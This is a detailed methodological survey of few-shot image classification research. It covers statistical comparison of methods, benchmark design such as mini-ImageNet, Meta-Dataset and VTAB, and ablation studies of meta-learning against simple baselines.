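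In *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared MAML with ordinary pre-training and found small average effect sizes. They argued that significance tests on 300 to 500 episodes flag too many trivial differences, so they declared a winner only when the effect size d exceeded the equivalent of a one-percentage-point difference, usually about 0.06. They acknowledged that this threshold was arbitrary.

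That rule does not account for the sampling error in d, so an effect size needs a confidence interval too. With 300 separate episodes per method, d has a 95% half-width of about 0.16. If both methods were run on the same episodes and their results had a correlation of 0.8, the half-width would fall to about 0.07, which is still larger than the threshold.

Cohen's d also depends on the test design. With the 5.85-point spread that Bontonou and colleagues measured, a one-point gain gives a d of 0.17, nearly double the earlier figure. Their episodes had more labelled images and many more test images per class, which makes accuracy less variable. Researchers should report the gain in percentage points alongside d, because a larger d may only mean that the test was less noisy.

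### Showing that two methods tie

A non-significant difference does not prove that two methods perform equally well. This matters for simple baselines because the usual claim is that the baseline does as well as the newer method. In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), two versions of the image classifier differed by 0.100 percentage points over three training runs, with a 95% interval from −0.622 to 0.822. The paper notes that the averages are close but does not call the versions equivalent, because three runs leave too much uncertainty.

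To support a claim that two methods are equivalent, a researcher can decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and check that the whole interval lies within that margin in either direction. Suppose the margin is one point and the observed difference is 0.1. In the paired design with a correlation of 0.8, the interval runs from −0.46 to 0.66, which supports equivalence to within a point. With separate episodes, it runs from −1.14 to 1.34, so either method could be more than a point better.

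### Images that appear in several episodes

The half-width formula treats episodes as independent, but they draw on the same limited set of images. The mini-ImageNet test set holds 12,000 images, and a 5-way 1-shot episode uses 80 of them, so 1,000 episodes use each image between six and seven times on average. The usual interval therefore estimates how the score would vary with new episodes from the same images, and leaves out the uncertainty from having those particular images.

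Lafargue and colleagues call this a closed interval. They also compute an open interval, which is meant to account for new images as well, by drawing episodes without reusing any image until the test set runs out. On mini-ImageNet this would allow only 150 episodes (12,000 images at 80 per episode). With a spread of 11 points, the half-width for one method would be 1.76 points. Even in a paired comparison with a correlation of 0.8, the half-width of the difference would be 1.11 points, so a one-point gain could not be distinguished from zero.

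They tested intervals with and without reuse of images across episodes on nine of the Meta-Dataset collections. With logistic regression on features from CLIP, a large pre-trained image model, the half-width on a test set of 840 texture photographs was 0.52 points with reuse and 4.50 without. On a collection of 7.7 million sketches, the interval without reuse was narrower, at 0.36 points against 0.66, because they could draw far more than the usual 600 episodes without repeating an image.

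Using fewer queries per episode leaves images for more episodes but makes each episode's score noisier. Lafargue and colleagues found that open confidence intervals were narrowest with about one query per class at 1-shot and five at 5-shot, instead of the usual 15.

On traffic signs, a fine-tuned network beat a nearest-centroid classifier on CLIP features when images could repeat, but lost in the paired test without repeats. Lafargue and colleagues concluded that a method can win on one dataset and lose on the wider population that dataset was drawn from. But their procedure may also have changed the mixture of classes. When classes differ in size and images can't be reused, the small classes run out of images first, so later episodes contain only the large ones. Without reuse, the accuracy of logistic regression on CLIP features fell from 82.99% to 77.02% on traffic signs, a drop much larger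 than the confidence intervals of about one point. The reversal may therefore reflect a different set of tasks instead of uncertainty about the images.

### The same 20 novel classes

Even when episodes are drawn without repeated images, every test uses the same 20 classes. Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, measured how much a different set of classes would change the result. They compared a Prototypical Network with a meta-learning method based on ridge regression, using 120 ImageNet classes that neither had seen in training. Over all 120 classes, the true gap between the two methods was 0.5 points. They then drew 100 random sets of 20 classes and tested both methods on 20,000 episodes from each set, which made the error from sampling episodes very small.

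The worse method came out ahead in 15% of the sets. In another 25%, the better method led by more than one point, at least twice the true gap. If the differences were roughly normal, these frequencies imply that the choice of classes alone produces a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.75 points. A 95% interval for the gap on new classes would then extend at least one point either side of the estimate, however many episodes the researcher ran.

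Comparisons between methods are more reliable when the test set has more classes. When Setlur and colleagues drew test sets from a pool of 552 classes, the worse method won 20% of the time with 20 classes per set, but never in 100 draws with 160. A paired test on 600 episodes can establish a one-point gain on mini-ImageNet's 20 test classes, but it is therefore weak evidence of a gain on new classes.

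### Retraining and selection

The usual confidence interval treats each trained network as fixed, so it leaves out the variation in scores from training again with another random seed, which changes the initial weights or the order of the images. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports a gap of about 0.5 points between the best and worst seeds on ImageNet, even though all runs started from the same pre-trained weights except in the last layer. With only a few training images per class, the variation can be larger. *Fair Comparison* (2021) trained ten networks on each of several small sets of bird photographs and found differences of several points between runs.

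How much scores vary between seeds depends on the network and the dataset. *PatchAdaNet* (2026), which studies networks that learn classes in successive groups, reports scores between 51.0% and 52.3% for five seeds on mini-ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, scores for the same type of network ranged from 17.9% to 28.5% over 15 seeds.

Suppose the accuracy of few-shot backbones had a standard deviation of 0.5 points between seeds. Two equally good methods, each trained once, would then differ by a point or more in about 16% of comparisons. With five runs of each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still extend about 0.7 points either side of the estimate. Using the same seed for both methods may not reduce this noise, because, as *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) points out, one seed can affect two methods very differently.

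According to the same paper, one training run is enough to support a claim about a particular trained network. For a claim about the method that produced it, the paper recommends varying the seed, resampling both the training and the test data, and computing an interval from all the results. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, would ideally also repeat the search for good settings, but they acknowledge that doing all of this takes too much computation to be practical.

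Choosing among many variants adds a bias that running more episodes from the same test does not reveal. Suppose a researcher tries 20 variants that are exactly as good as the baseline. Each has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better at the usual 95% level. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one appears significantly better is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. If the researcher published only that variant, with its ordinary interval, a chance result would look like an improvement.

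Researchers can avoid inflating a method's accuracy by using the validation classes to choose among its variants, but Bontonou and colleagues note that settings are often tuned on the test set instead. This can raise reported accuracy by as much as the gains being claimed. On FC100, Setlur and colleagues found that the version of a network with the best validation score was 0.7 to 1.2 points less accurate on the test classes than the most accurate version from the same training run. A researcher who chose by test score would report accuracy that much higher without improving the method.

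### Measuring the hardness of an episode

Dhillon and colleagues also proposed measuring how hard each episode is, so that researchers could compare results across tasks with different numbers of classes and examples. A separate reference network, a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, turns the images into feature vectors. A nearest-centroid classifier with cosine similarity then gives each query a probability for every class. The hardness of an episode with support set S and query set Q is

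Ω(Q; S) = (1/|Q|) Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∈Q log[(1 − p(y | x)) / p(y | x)],

where p(y | x) is the probability of the correct class. This is the average log-odds of a wrong answer. A query adds 0 if the correct class has a probability of 50%, and 1.39 if it has 20%. The measure does not depend on the method under test, so every method gets the same hardness value for a given episode.

Dhillon and colleagues plotted accuracy against hardness for episodes with 5 to 160 classes and found that accuracy fell roughly linearly as hardness increased. They suggested comparing methods by the area under the fitted line, which would also discourage tuning separately for each type of task. On mini-ImageNet, the area was 208 for transductive fine-tuning and 194 for the classifier it starts from. The plot showed that fine-tuning helped most on easy episodes and made little difference on hard ones, a pattern that would not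 be visible in a single average.

Much of the range in hardness probably reflects the number of classes. If the reference classifier gives all N classes equal probability, the hardness is log(N − 1), which is 1.39 for 5 classes and 5.07 for 160. Episodes of a single type followed a different, steeper line, so the overall line is a poor guide to differences among them. The reference network had also trained on the ImageNet classes from which mini-ImageNet takes its novel classes, so an episode with low hardness may still be difficult for a network that was not trained on them. Dhillon and colleagues left testing the measure to later work. To compare two methods on one type of task, pairing is simpler and removes shared difficulty without a reference network.

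### What to report

A researcher who compares a new method with a simple baseline should report:

- the difference in percentage points, with a 95% interval from shared episodes
- the number of episodes, the standard deviation between them and the accuracies on each one, so that others can pair their own results
- Cohen's d, with the standard deviation used to calculate it
- the number of training runs per method and the variation between them
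- the number of novel classes, and whether images could appear in more than one episode
- how many variants the researcher tried, and which data decided between them

For the worked example, a suitable statement would be: "The new method scored 1.0 point higher than the baseline (95% interval 0.4 to 1.6) on 600 shared episodes from 20 novel classes, with one training run per method. The standard deviation between episodes was 11 points (d = 0.09). The interval does not account for variation from retraining or from using new classes."

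## Choosing test tasks that can separate the methods

A precise comparison is of little use if the test tasks do not require the ability a new method is supposed to add. Researchers credit meta-learning with quick adaptation to new tasks, but when the base and novel classes come from the same dataset, good features may be enough with little adaptation. When Chen and colleagues trained networks on mini-ImageNet and tested them on photographs of birds, the ranking of the methods changed and the simplest baseline performed best.

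### Why similar classes hide differences

A few-shot classifier can succeed because its features already separate the new classes, or because it uses the support set to identify which features matter. The novel classes of mini-ImageNet are ordinary objects and animals, like the base classes, so a network that separates the 64 base classes has probably learned features that also separate the 20 novel ones. Averaging the features of the support images is then nearly enough to classify new images. In the 5-shot tests of Luo and colleagues, adapting every weight gained less than a point over logistic regression, so the benchmark can hardly show which method adapts best.

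Triantafillou and colleagues argued in 2019 that mini-ImageNet, like Omniglot, was close to the limit of its usefulness, because most recent methods had similar accuracy once they used networks of similar size.

### From everyday photographs to birds

Chen and colleagues trained their six methods on the base classes of mini-ImageNet and tested them on the 50 novel bird species of CUB. The table compares the methods' scores on this test with their scores when trained and tested on the same dataset. All scores are for 5-way 5-shot tasks with a ResNet-18.

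| Method | mini-ImageNet to mini-ImageNet | CUB to CUB | mini-ImageNet to CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.27 | 82.85 | 65.57 |
| Baseline++ | 75.68 | 83.58 | 62.04 |
| Matching Networks | 68.88 | 84.45 | 53.07 |
| Prototypical Networks | 73.68 | 86.64 | 62.02 |
| MAML | 65.72 | 83.47 | 51.34 |
| Relation Networks | 69.83 | 84.05 | 57.71 |

The plain Baseline scored lowest when both sets of classes were birds, but highest when only the novel classes were birds. Its lead of 3.5 points in the last column is well outside the confidence intervals of about 0.7 points. The gap between the best and worst methods also grew, from 4 points within CUB to 14 points after the change of dataset.

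Chen and colleagues attributed the result to adaptation, because the Baseline trains a new layer on the support images and the meta-learning methods adapt much less to them. They tested this explanation by adapting the meta-learning methods further, training a new final layer for Matching Networks and taking 100 gradient steps with MAML. Both improved substantially, especially on the birds. Further adaptation could lower the accuracy of Prototypical Networks when the base and novel classes were similar.

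The Baseline differed from its rivals both in how it trained the backbone and in how much it adapted at test time, and the extra experiment suggests that the second difference mattered a lot. Its win therefore does not show that whole-classification training gives better features for birds. Baseline++ also adapts its final layer, yet it lost its small lead over the Baseline. Chen and colleagues suggested that its features had become less adaptable because it was trained to cluster each base class tightly.

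A change of dataset does not always favour the baseline. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues trained a four-layer network on Omniglot without its Latin letters and tested it on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and English letters. At 1-shot, the Baseline scored 63.94% and the four meta-learning methods scored between 70.43% and 75.55%. At 5-shot, all the methods were within three percentage points of each other. Chen and colleagues attributed the Baseline's weaker result to overfitting, because they had trained without data augmentation, so this test may understate how well the baseline can do.

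### How Meta-Dataset varies its tasks

Photographs of birds are only one kind of new task. Meta-Dataset's sampling procedure varies almost everything that mini-ImageNet holds fixed:

1. Pick one of the ten datasets at random.
2. Pick the classes. For most datasets, the number of classes is random, from 5 up to 50 or as many as the dataset has. An Omniglot episode uses characters from a single alphabet. An ImageNet episode uses the classes under one node of ImageNet's category tree, so some episodes require much finer distinctions than others.
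3. Set aside the same number of queries for each class, at most 10.
4. Choose a random size for the support set, up to 500 images in total and 100 per class. Divide it roughly in proportion to the size of each class in the dataset, with some random variation, so that common classes have more labelled examples than rare ones.

Triantafillou and colleagues also split the ImageNet classes by meaning. All 130 test classes are devices and all 158 validation classes are carnivores, which leaves 712 for training.

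Meta-Dataset compares two baselines with five meta-learning methods. The stronger baseline, Finetune, trains a new output layer on the support set and can also adjust the backbone. The strongest meta-learning method is Proto-MAML, which the paper introduced. It is a version of MAML whose final layer starts from the class prototypes. After training on ImageNet alone, Proto-MAML averages 57.5% accuracy over the ten datasets, and Finetune averages 57.0%.

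That near-tie hides large differences in both directions, even between the two test-only datasets. On traffic signs, Finetune scored 66.79% and the best meta-learning method 50.93%. On MSCOCO, Finetune scored 34.86% and Proto-MAML 43.74%. A researcher who had held out only one of these datasets would have drawn a confident conclusion about domain shift that depended on which dataset it was.

The range of support-set sizes in a benchmark also helps determine which method wins on average. Prototypical Networks and Proto-MAML did best with very few examples per class but soon stopped improving, while Finetune gained more from each additional example.

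### Logistic regression on Meta-Dataset

Tian and colleagues tested their logistic-regression baseline on Meta-Dataset with a ResNet-18 trained only on the ImageNet training classes. For each dataset, they compared its accuracy with the highest that Triantafillou and colleagues had reported across seven methods and three types of network.

| Dataset | Best earlier score | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
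| ImageNet | 50.50 | 60.14 |
| Omniglot | 63.37 | 64.92 |
| Aircraft | 68.69 | 63.12 |
| Birds | 68.66 | 77.69 |
| Textures | 69.05 | 78.59 |
| Quick Draw | 51.52 | 62.48 |
| Fungi | 39.96 | 47.12 |
| Flowers | 87.15 | 91.60 |
| Traffic signs | 66.79 | 77.51 |
| MSCOCO | 43.74 | 57.00 |
| Mean | 60.94 | 68.02 |

Logistic regression beat the best earlier method on nine of the ten datasets and by 7.1 points on average. Choosing the best earlier method separately for each dataset favored the earlier work, because no single method had reached an average of 60.94%. Logistic regression lost only on Aircraft, to the Finetune baseline, which scored 68.69%, while the best meta-learning method scored 56.24%.

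The comparison is weaker evidence about training methods than these margins suggest, because the earlier scores came from another team's training setup. Both teams' simple baselines used whole-classification training on the same ImageNet classes, but Tian and colleagues' logistic regression averaged 68.0% and the other team's Finetune baseline averaged 57.0%. This 11-point gap is larger than logistic regression's lead over the best earlier scores. Some of the gap may come from the classifier, but image size, augmentation and training length are likely causes too, and a meta-learning method might have scored higher with the same changes.

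Triantafillou and colleagues tested the effect of episodic training more cleanly, within one setup. They replaced it with whole-classification training in three meta-learning methods and kept each method's classification rule. Episodic training usually gave a small benefit when the models were trained on ImageNet alone. When they were trained on all the datasets, that benefit often disappeared, and episodic training sometimes lowered accuracy.

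### Fewer support sets, higher scores

If few-shot benchmarks measured how well a model had learned to learn, training on more varied tasks should raise the score. Setlur, Li and Smith (2020), in *Is Support Set Diversity Necessary for Meta-Learning?*, tested this by removing most of the variety. Before training, they randomly picked a few images of each base class, and every training episode took its support set from those images. On 5-shot mini-ImageNet, this replaced about 640 billion possible sets of five images per class with a single one. The classes and queries still varied between episodes, so the network still learned from all the images. Validation and test episodes were unchanged.

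Accuracy usually rose. A Prototypical Network with a ResNet-12 went from 76.28% to 77.30% on 5-shot mini-ImageNet, and from 76.25% to 78.19% when each training episode included all 64 classes. The confidence intervals were about 0.3 points. Gains were smaller on CIFAR-FS and with two other meta-learning methods. But accuracy fell from 69.65% to 67.33% with a four-layer network, and Setlur and colleagues suspected that the change helps only large networks. In a separate study, *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning* (2022) found that limiting the variety of training tasks left accuracy about the same.

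A year later, Setlur and colleagues tested the networks on new episodes made from the base classes, using images that had not appeared in training. Fixed support sets had improved accuracy on new classes, but they lowered it on these episodes, which were the kind of task the networks had trained on.

### Same tasks or new tasks

Setlur and colleagues explain this result by distinguishing two goals: doing well on new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, and doing well on tasks from a different distribution. Much of the theory of meta-learning assumes the first goal, but the standard benchmarks test the second, even when researchers split the classes at random.

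In meta-learning, each example is a task, not a class. If training and test tasks both came from one pool of 100 classes, the chance that 1,000 random 5-way training tasks would all miss a particular class would be 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²³. The training tasks of mini-ImageNet miss 36 of its 100 classes, so they cannot be a random sample of all the tasks that could be made from those classes.

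Some applications need the first kind of generalisation. A phone keyboard that recognises its owner's handwriting, for example, must adapt to a new writer but not to new characters. Setlur and colleagues built one such test from the handwriting of about 3,500 people, split by writer, and another from photographs of shoes, in which each task is to learn one shopper's taste. They compared three meta-learning methods that differ in the classifier fitted to the support features.

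| Test tasks | Prototypical Networks | Ridge regression | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| new writers, same characters | 94.72 | 94.71 | 94.22 |
| new shoppers, after 50 training tasks | 77.67 | 74.75 | 74.06 |
| new classes of mini-ImageNet (5-shot) | 76.22 | 77.20 | 77.72 |

Prototypical Networks were first or tied for first on tasks of the familiar kind and last of the three on new classes. The ranking of simple baselines also depended on the kind of task. On new classes of mini-ImageNet and tieredImageNet, the baseline of Chen and colleagues and the one from *Meta-Baseline* outperformed all four meta-learning methods tested. On new episodes from the base classes, neither beat the best of the four. A baseline's win on mini-ImageNet is therefore evidence about learning new classes, and it may not hold for a service where the users are new but the classes are familiar.

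The distinction also affects model selection, because the validation classes form a different distribution of tasks from both the training and test classes. Setlur and colleagues saved the model after every pass through the training data and ranked the saved versions by validation accuracy and by test accuracy. The two rankings agreed well on the shoe tasks, where validation and test tasks had the same distribution, but only weakly on CIFAR-FS and FC100. In one run on mini-ImageNet, accuracy on the novel classes began to fall after pass 30, while validation accuracy did not. From then on, the rank correlation between the two was −0.12.

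Researchers can instead select a version of the model by its accuracy on new images of the base classes. This worked well for a Prototypical Network on tieredImageNet, but on CIFAR-FS it would have chosen a much worse version, because base-class accuracy kept rising while novel-class accuracy fell. Neither rule is reliable everywhere, so a researcher should choose one in advance and apply it to both the baseline and the new method.

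### Satellite images, skin lesions and X-rays

Images of birds and traffic signs are still ordinary photographs. In *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, Guo, Codella and colleagues (2019) assembled four test datasets that are progressively less like ordinary photographs. The pictures of diseased crops are natural images of an unusual subject. The satellite images lack perspective, the close-ups of skin lesions also do not show natural scenes, and the chest X-rays lack colour as well.

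All the meta-learning methods did worse than simple fine-tuning, by 12.8 percentage points on average, and in some cases worse than a network with random weights. Older meta-learning methods beat newer ones, which suggests that some of the progress on the standard benchmarks did not carry over to these tasks. An add-on designed for domain shift had helped on natural images but did not help here. Accuracy tended to fall as the images became less like photographs, which Guo and colleagues had intended.

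Later work narrowed the claim. *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Meta Fine-Tuning* (2020) used episodes to prepare a network for fine-tuning, and found this slightly better than simple fine-tuning on the datasets closer to mini-ImageNet and slightly worse on the distant ones. *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification via Adversarial Task Augmentation* (2021) gave its meta-learning methods and fine-tuning the same 15 artificial variants per class at test time, and the meta-learning methods clearly won. But they had also trained on deliberately difficult tasks, with no equivalent for the fine-tuned network, so the result does not isolate the effect of training in episodes.

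Researchers still use these four datasets, for example in *Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026). But the skin dataset has only seven classes, which allow just 21 5-way combinations, so even thousands of episodes provide little evidence about other skin conditions.

### A joint test for transfer and meta-learning

By 2021, two groups of researchers were studying few-shot learning on separate benchmarks. One group used Meta-Dataset. The other pre-trained large networks, fine-tuned them, and tested them on VTAB, a set of 19 varied tasks with 1,000 labelled images each. *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* (Dumoulin et al., 2021) combined the two benchmarks after removing overlapping datasets. The scores below are from *Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* (2021),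 which added Simple CNAPs, a newer meta-learning method, trained on larger images.

| Method | Meta-Dataset part | VTAB part |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Networks | 60.3 | 40.2 |
| Proto-MAML | 64.2 | 45.0 |
| fine-tuning baseline from Meta-Dataset | 63.4 | 55.6 |
| Simple CNAPs with larger images | 73.9 | 51.4 |
| Big Transfer (pre-training and fine-tuning) | 71.5 | 64.3 |

The first three methods used the same type of network and started from the same ImageNet weights. Proto-MAML beat the fine-tuning baseline by 0.8 points on Meta-Dataset but lost to it by 10.6 on VTAB. Dumoulin and colleagues pointed out that Proto-MAML takes very few steps on the support set, which appeared to hurt it more than its specially trained starting weights helped. Simple CNAPs likewise beat Big Transfer on Meta-Dataset and lost to it on VTAB. Larger support sets probably explain part of the pattern, since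 going from 20 examples to 1,000 helps a method more if it adapts more.

The largest version of Big Transfer, pre-trained on 300 million images, had the best average on both parts. But on Omniglot and Quick Draw, which consist of drawn characters or sketches, it did worse than a much smaller meta-learning method trained only on ImageNet. On Omniglot, larger networks did worse than smaller ones.

Dumoulin and colleagues also tested whether overlap between the pre-training data and the test tasks explained the results. Deleting copies of the test images from the pre-training data made almost no difference, but deleting every class related to aircraft, birds or fungi, about 3% of the data, sharply lowered accuracy on aircraft and birds. So pre-training may already have covered a class that is meant to be new in the benchmark, and a high score may then reflect that coverage more than how the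 method learns from a few examples.

### Choosing tasks before seeing results

The methods' rankings reverse so often between tasks that a researcher who chose the test tasks after seeing the scores could support almost any ranking. The safest way to choose tasks is to start with the claim that the new method is meant to support.

| Claim | Suitable test tasks |
|---|---|
| The method learns new classes of a familiar kind. | new classes from the training dataset, preferably 100 or more |
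| It adapts to unfamiliar kinds of image. | several datasets that differ from the training data in different ways |
| It serves new users who share the same classes. | new users, or new images of the base classes |
| It works for any number of classes and examples. | episodes that vary both, with results reported for each range |

For the first two claims, the researcher should check how closely the backbone's training data matches the novel classes. For a small network, this means comparing the training classes with the novel classes. For a large pre-trained one, it may require searching the training data for related classes, or choosing tasks from a period or source that the data cannot include.

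The tasks should also allow methods to score differently. Researchers can check this by running existing methods on validation tasks before running the new one. If a nearest-centroid classifier on fixed features scores as well as full fine-tuning, the tasks give little information about adaptation. The tasks are too easy if both methods score close to 100%, and too hard if neither does better than a network with random weights.

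Using more base classes makes the ranking of methods more stable, as does using more novel classes. When Setlur and colleagues cut the base classes of tieredImageNet from 351 to 64, the worse method scored higher on random sets of 20 novel classes about twice as often.

Finally, the researcher should decide in advance how to combine results across datasets. On Meta-Dataset with ImageNet training, Triantafillou and colleagues ranked the methods on each dataset and averaged the ranks, which put Prototypical Networks (2.65) ahead of the Finetune baseline (2.9). Averaging the accuracies instead puts Finetune ahead, by 57.0% to 56.1%. Separate averages for datasets that contributed training classes and datasets that did not are more informative than either overall average. *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* uses a later protocol that allows this, with five unseen datasets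 when methods train on eight datasets and twelve when they train only on ImageNet.

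## Finding out what produces the accuracy

Because a tie with a simple baseline does not show where the accuracy comes from, researchers removed or exchanged parts of the methods one at a time. In most of these tests, accuracy on the standard benchmarks came mainly from the backbone's features. Adapting the features to each new task added little, and training on episodes was often unnecessary or harmful. But adapting the backbone helped a good deal on images unlike the training data.

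### Quick learning or reused features

MAML trains initial weights from which a few gradient steps should produce a good classifier. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) compared two explanations for its accuracy. The gradient steps might change the features substantially to suit each task (rapid learning), or the initial features might already suit new tasks and hardly change (feature reuse). The last layer has to change in either case, because the same output may stand for dogs in one episode and aeroplanes in the next, so the explanations differ only about the earlier layers.

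In one experiment, a four-layer network was trained with ordinary MAML. At test time, some of its convolutional layers were frozen while the remaining layers took their usual ten gradient steps.

| Frozen layers | mini-ImageNet 1-shot | mini-ImageNet 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| none | 46.9 | 63.1 |
| first | 46.5 | 63.0 |
| first two | 46.4 | 62.6 |
| first three | 46.3 | 61.2 |
| all four | 46.3 | 61.0 |

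Freezing all four layers lowered accuracy by 0.6 points at 1-shot and 2.1 at 5-shot. Raghu and colleagues wrote that this "hardly affects accuracy", which fairly describes the 1-shot result. The 5-shot loss is small but clearly larger than their reported margins of about half a point.

They also used canonical correlation analysis to measure how much each layer's output changed during the gradient steps. This technique finds the weighted combinations of two layers' units that are most strongly correlated over a set of images, and gives a similarity between 0 and 1. The convolutional layers' outputs before and after adaptation had a similarity above 0.9, while the last layer's had a similarity below 0.5. For comparison, the convolutional layers of two networks trained separately with MAML had an average similarity of 0.51. The difference between the convolutional layers and the last layer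 was already present a third of the way through training.

These results suggested a simpler method, ANIL (Almost No Inner Loop), which adapts only the last layer, both in training and at test time. A variant, NIL (No Inner Loop), takes a network trained with ANIL and discards its last layer for testing. It classifies a query by its cosine similarity to the support images, as Matching Networks do, without adapting the network at test time.

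| Method | Layers adapted at test time | Omniglot 20-way 1-shot | mini-ImageNet 1-shot | mini-ImageNet 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | all | 93.7 | 46.9 | 63.1 |
| ANIL | last | 96.2 | 46.7 | 61.5 |
| NIL | none | 96.7 | 48.0 | 62.2 |

ANIL was 1.7 times as fast as MAML per training step and 4.1 times as fast at test time. It scored nearly the same as MAML, so adapting the convolutional layers is largely unnecessary for these scores. ANIL still trains on episodes, so the result does not show whether episodic training is necessary.

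Raghu and colleagues concluded that MAML produces better features than ordinary whole-classification training. With the NIL classifier, a network trained by MAML scored 48.4% at 1-shot on mini-ImageNet, one trained by whole-classification scored 39.7%, and one with random weights scored 32.9%. But Luo and colleagues later found the opposite with four-layer networks. With a nearest-centroid classifier on scaled features, their whole-classification network scored 51.68% and their MAML network 46.24%. Raghu and colleagues' 39.7% is also more than eight points below SimpleShot's score with a four-layer network and scaled features, so they probably trained their ordinary classifier poorly or used too narrow a network for it.

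### More adaptation at test time

MAML may reuse features partly because a few small gradient steps cannot change them much. In the 2019 comparison by Chen and colleagues, longer adaptation to the support set helped both MAML and Matching Networks, most of all on the bird images. The test does not show which part of MAML benefited, because the extra steps changed both the features and the last layer.

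Relation Networks needed a different procedure because their features are not single vectors. Chen and colleagues split each class's five support images into three support images and two queries, then fine-tuned the comparison network on them. This helped less than the other procedure did.

Testing a network with a different classification rule from the one used in training does not always lower its accuracy. When Luo and colleagues fitted logistic regression to the scaled features of a Prototypical Network, it scored 75.46% at 5-shot on mini-ImageNet, compared with 74.99% for the network's own nearest-centroid rule. In 2019, Chen and colleagues had found that giving Prototypical Networks a new final layer sometimes lowered their accuracy, and attributed the drop to the mismatch between the training and testing rules. Their result may have depended on how they trained the new layer.

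### Pairs of images that episodes leave out

Laenen and Bertinetto studied the other part of meta-learning, training on episodes. They chose Prototypical Networks and Matching Networks because neither method changes weights at test time, so they could remove the episodes from training and leave the rest of each method almost unchanged.

Both methods learn from distances between images. The network should give similar features to two photographs of lions, but not to photographs of a lion and a vase. Every image in a training batch has a label, so the network could learn from every pair. But an episode splits the batch into a support set and a query set and compares only queries with support images, leaving out pairs within either set. Matching Networks makes these comparisons directly, while Prototypical Networks compares queries with the class averages of the support images.

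An episode with w classes, each with n support images and m queries, uses w²mn pairs. The batch contains w(m + n) images, which can form w(m + n)(w(m + n) − 1)/2 pairs. Snell and colleagues trained their 5-shot Prototypical Networks with w = 20, n = 5 and m = 15.

| Pairs in a batch of 400 images | Used by the episode | Available |
|---|---|---|
| same class | 1,500 | 3,800 |
| different classes | 28,500 | 76,000 |
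| total | 30,000 | 79,800 |

To use all the pairs, Laenen and Bertinetto turned to an older loss, neighbourhood component analysis (NCA). For a batch B of images with feature vectors zᵢ and labels yᵢ, the loss is

−(1/|B|) Σᵢ log [ Σⱼ exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²) / Σₖ exp(−‖zᵢ − zₖ‖²) ],

where j runs over the other images of the same class as i, and k over all the other images in the batch. It is almost the loss of Matching Networks with Euclidean distance, except that each image is compared with all the others. Batches are ordinary random samples, so there is no number of classes, support images or queries to choose.

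The scores below are for a ResNet-12 with nearest-centroid classification, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | mini-ImageNet 1-shot / 5-shot | CIFAR-FS 1-shot / 5-shot | tieredImageNet 1-shot / 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Networks, original episodes | 59.78 / 75.42 | 69.94 / 84.01 | 65.80 / 81.26 |
| Prototypical Networks, tuned episodes | 61.32 / 77.77 | 70.41 / 84.61 | 66.89 / 82.20 |
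| NCA, no episodes | 62.55 / 78.27 | 72.49 / 85.15 | 68.35 / 83.20 |

Training without episodes beat tuned episodic training in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. On mini-ImageNet, some of the lead may come from an extra layer that Laenen and Bertinetto used during NCA training. They also tried the layer with the episodic methods, but it did not improve their results.

They ran two further tests to check that the missing pairs were responsible. In one, they trained with NCA but discarded a random fraction of the pairs in each batch. Accuracy fell as they discarded more, and the episodic methods scored about as well as NCA did with the same number of pairs. Dividing a batch into support and query sets therefore had about the same effect as discarding pairs at random.

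In the other, they changed Prototypical Networks into NCA step by step. Training without class averages lowered 5-shot accuracy slightly. Removing the division between support and query images, while still averaging some of them, raised it modestly. Making both changes raised accuracy to NCA's level. With 256 images per batch, this version used 32,640 pairs, about twice as many as the version that only dropped the averages.

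The number of pairs does not fully explain the accuracy. On the validation classes of CIFAR-FS, episodes with 56,320 pairs gave 60.53% 1-shot accuracy, while episodes with 61,440 pairs gave 59.85%. The episodes with fewer pairs overall had nearly twice as many pairs from the same class, which are much rarer than pairs from different classes. The argument also does not apply directly to MAML, which needs to test its adapted weights on images they were not fitted to.

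### Accuracy on base classes and novel classes

Chen, Liu and colleagues tested whether episodic training is still useful after whole-classification training. Their method, Meta-Baseline, starts from their nearest-centroid baseline and continues training the backbone on episodes of base classes. It keeps the baseline's classification rule but multiplies the cosine similarity by a learned factor.

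On mini-ImageNet, the second stage raised accuracy from 58.91% to 63.17% at 1-shot and from 77.76% to 79.26% at 5-shot. The 1-shot gain was smaller, at 2.75 points, on the 800 fixed episodes used for the ablations. On tieredImageNet, the second stage added 0.55 points at 1-shot and nothing at 5-shot.

During the second stage, however, accuracy on the novel classes could start to fall, and training on larger datasets did not prevent this. To investigate, Chen, Liu and colleagues measured base-class generalisation, which is accuracy on episodes made from new images of the base classes, and novel-class generalisation, which is accuracy on episodes made from new classes. Base-class generalisation kept improving while novel-class generalisation fell. The network was becoming specialised in the base classes, which they call class-level overfitting. Memorising the training images could not fully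 explain this result, because the network also did better on new images of the base classes.

They then trained Meta-Baseline from random weights, skipping the whole-classification stage. The scores are for a ResNet-12 on mini-ImageNet.

| Training | Base classes 1-shot | Novel classes 1-shot | Base classes 5-shot | Novel classes 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole-classification, then episodes | 86.42 | 63.33 | 93.54 | 80.02 |
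| episodes only | 86.74 | 58.54 | 94.47 | 74.95 |

Without the first stage of whole-classification training, the network did slightly better on base classes but about five points worse on novel ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggested that whole-classification training gives features that transfer better to novel classes, while episodic training gives features that work better for few-shot tasks on base classes.

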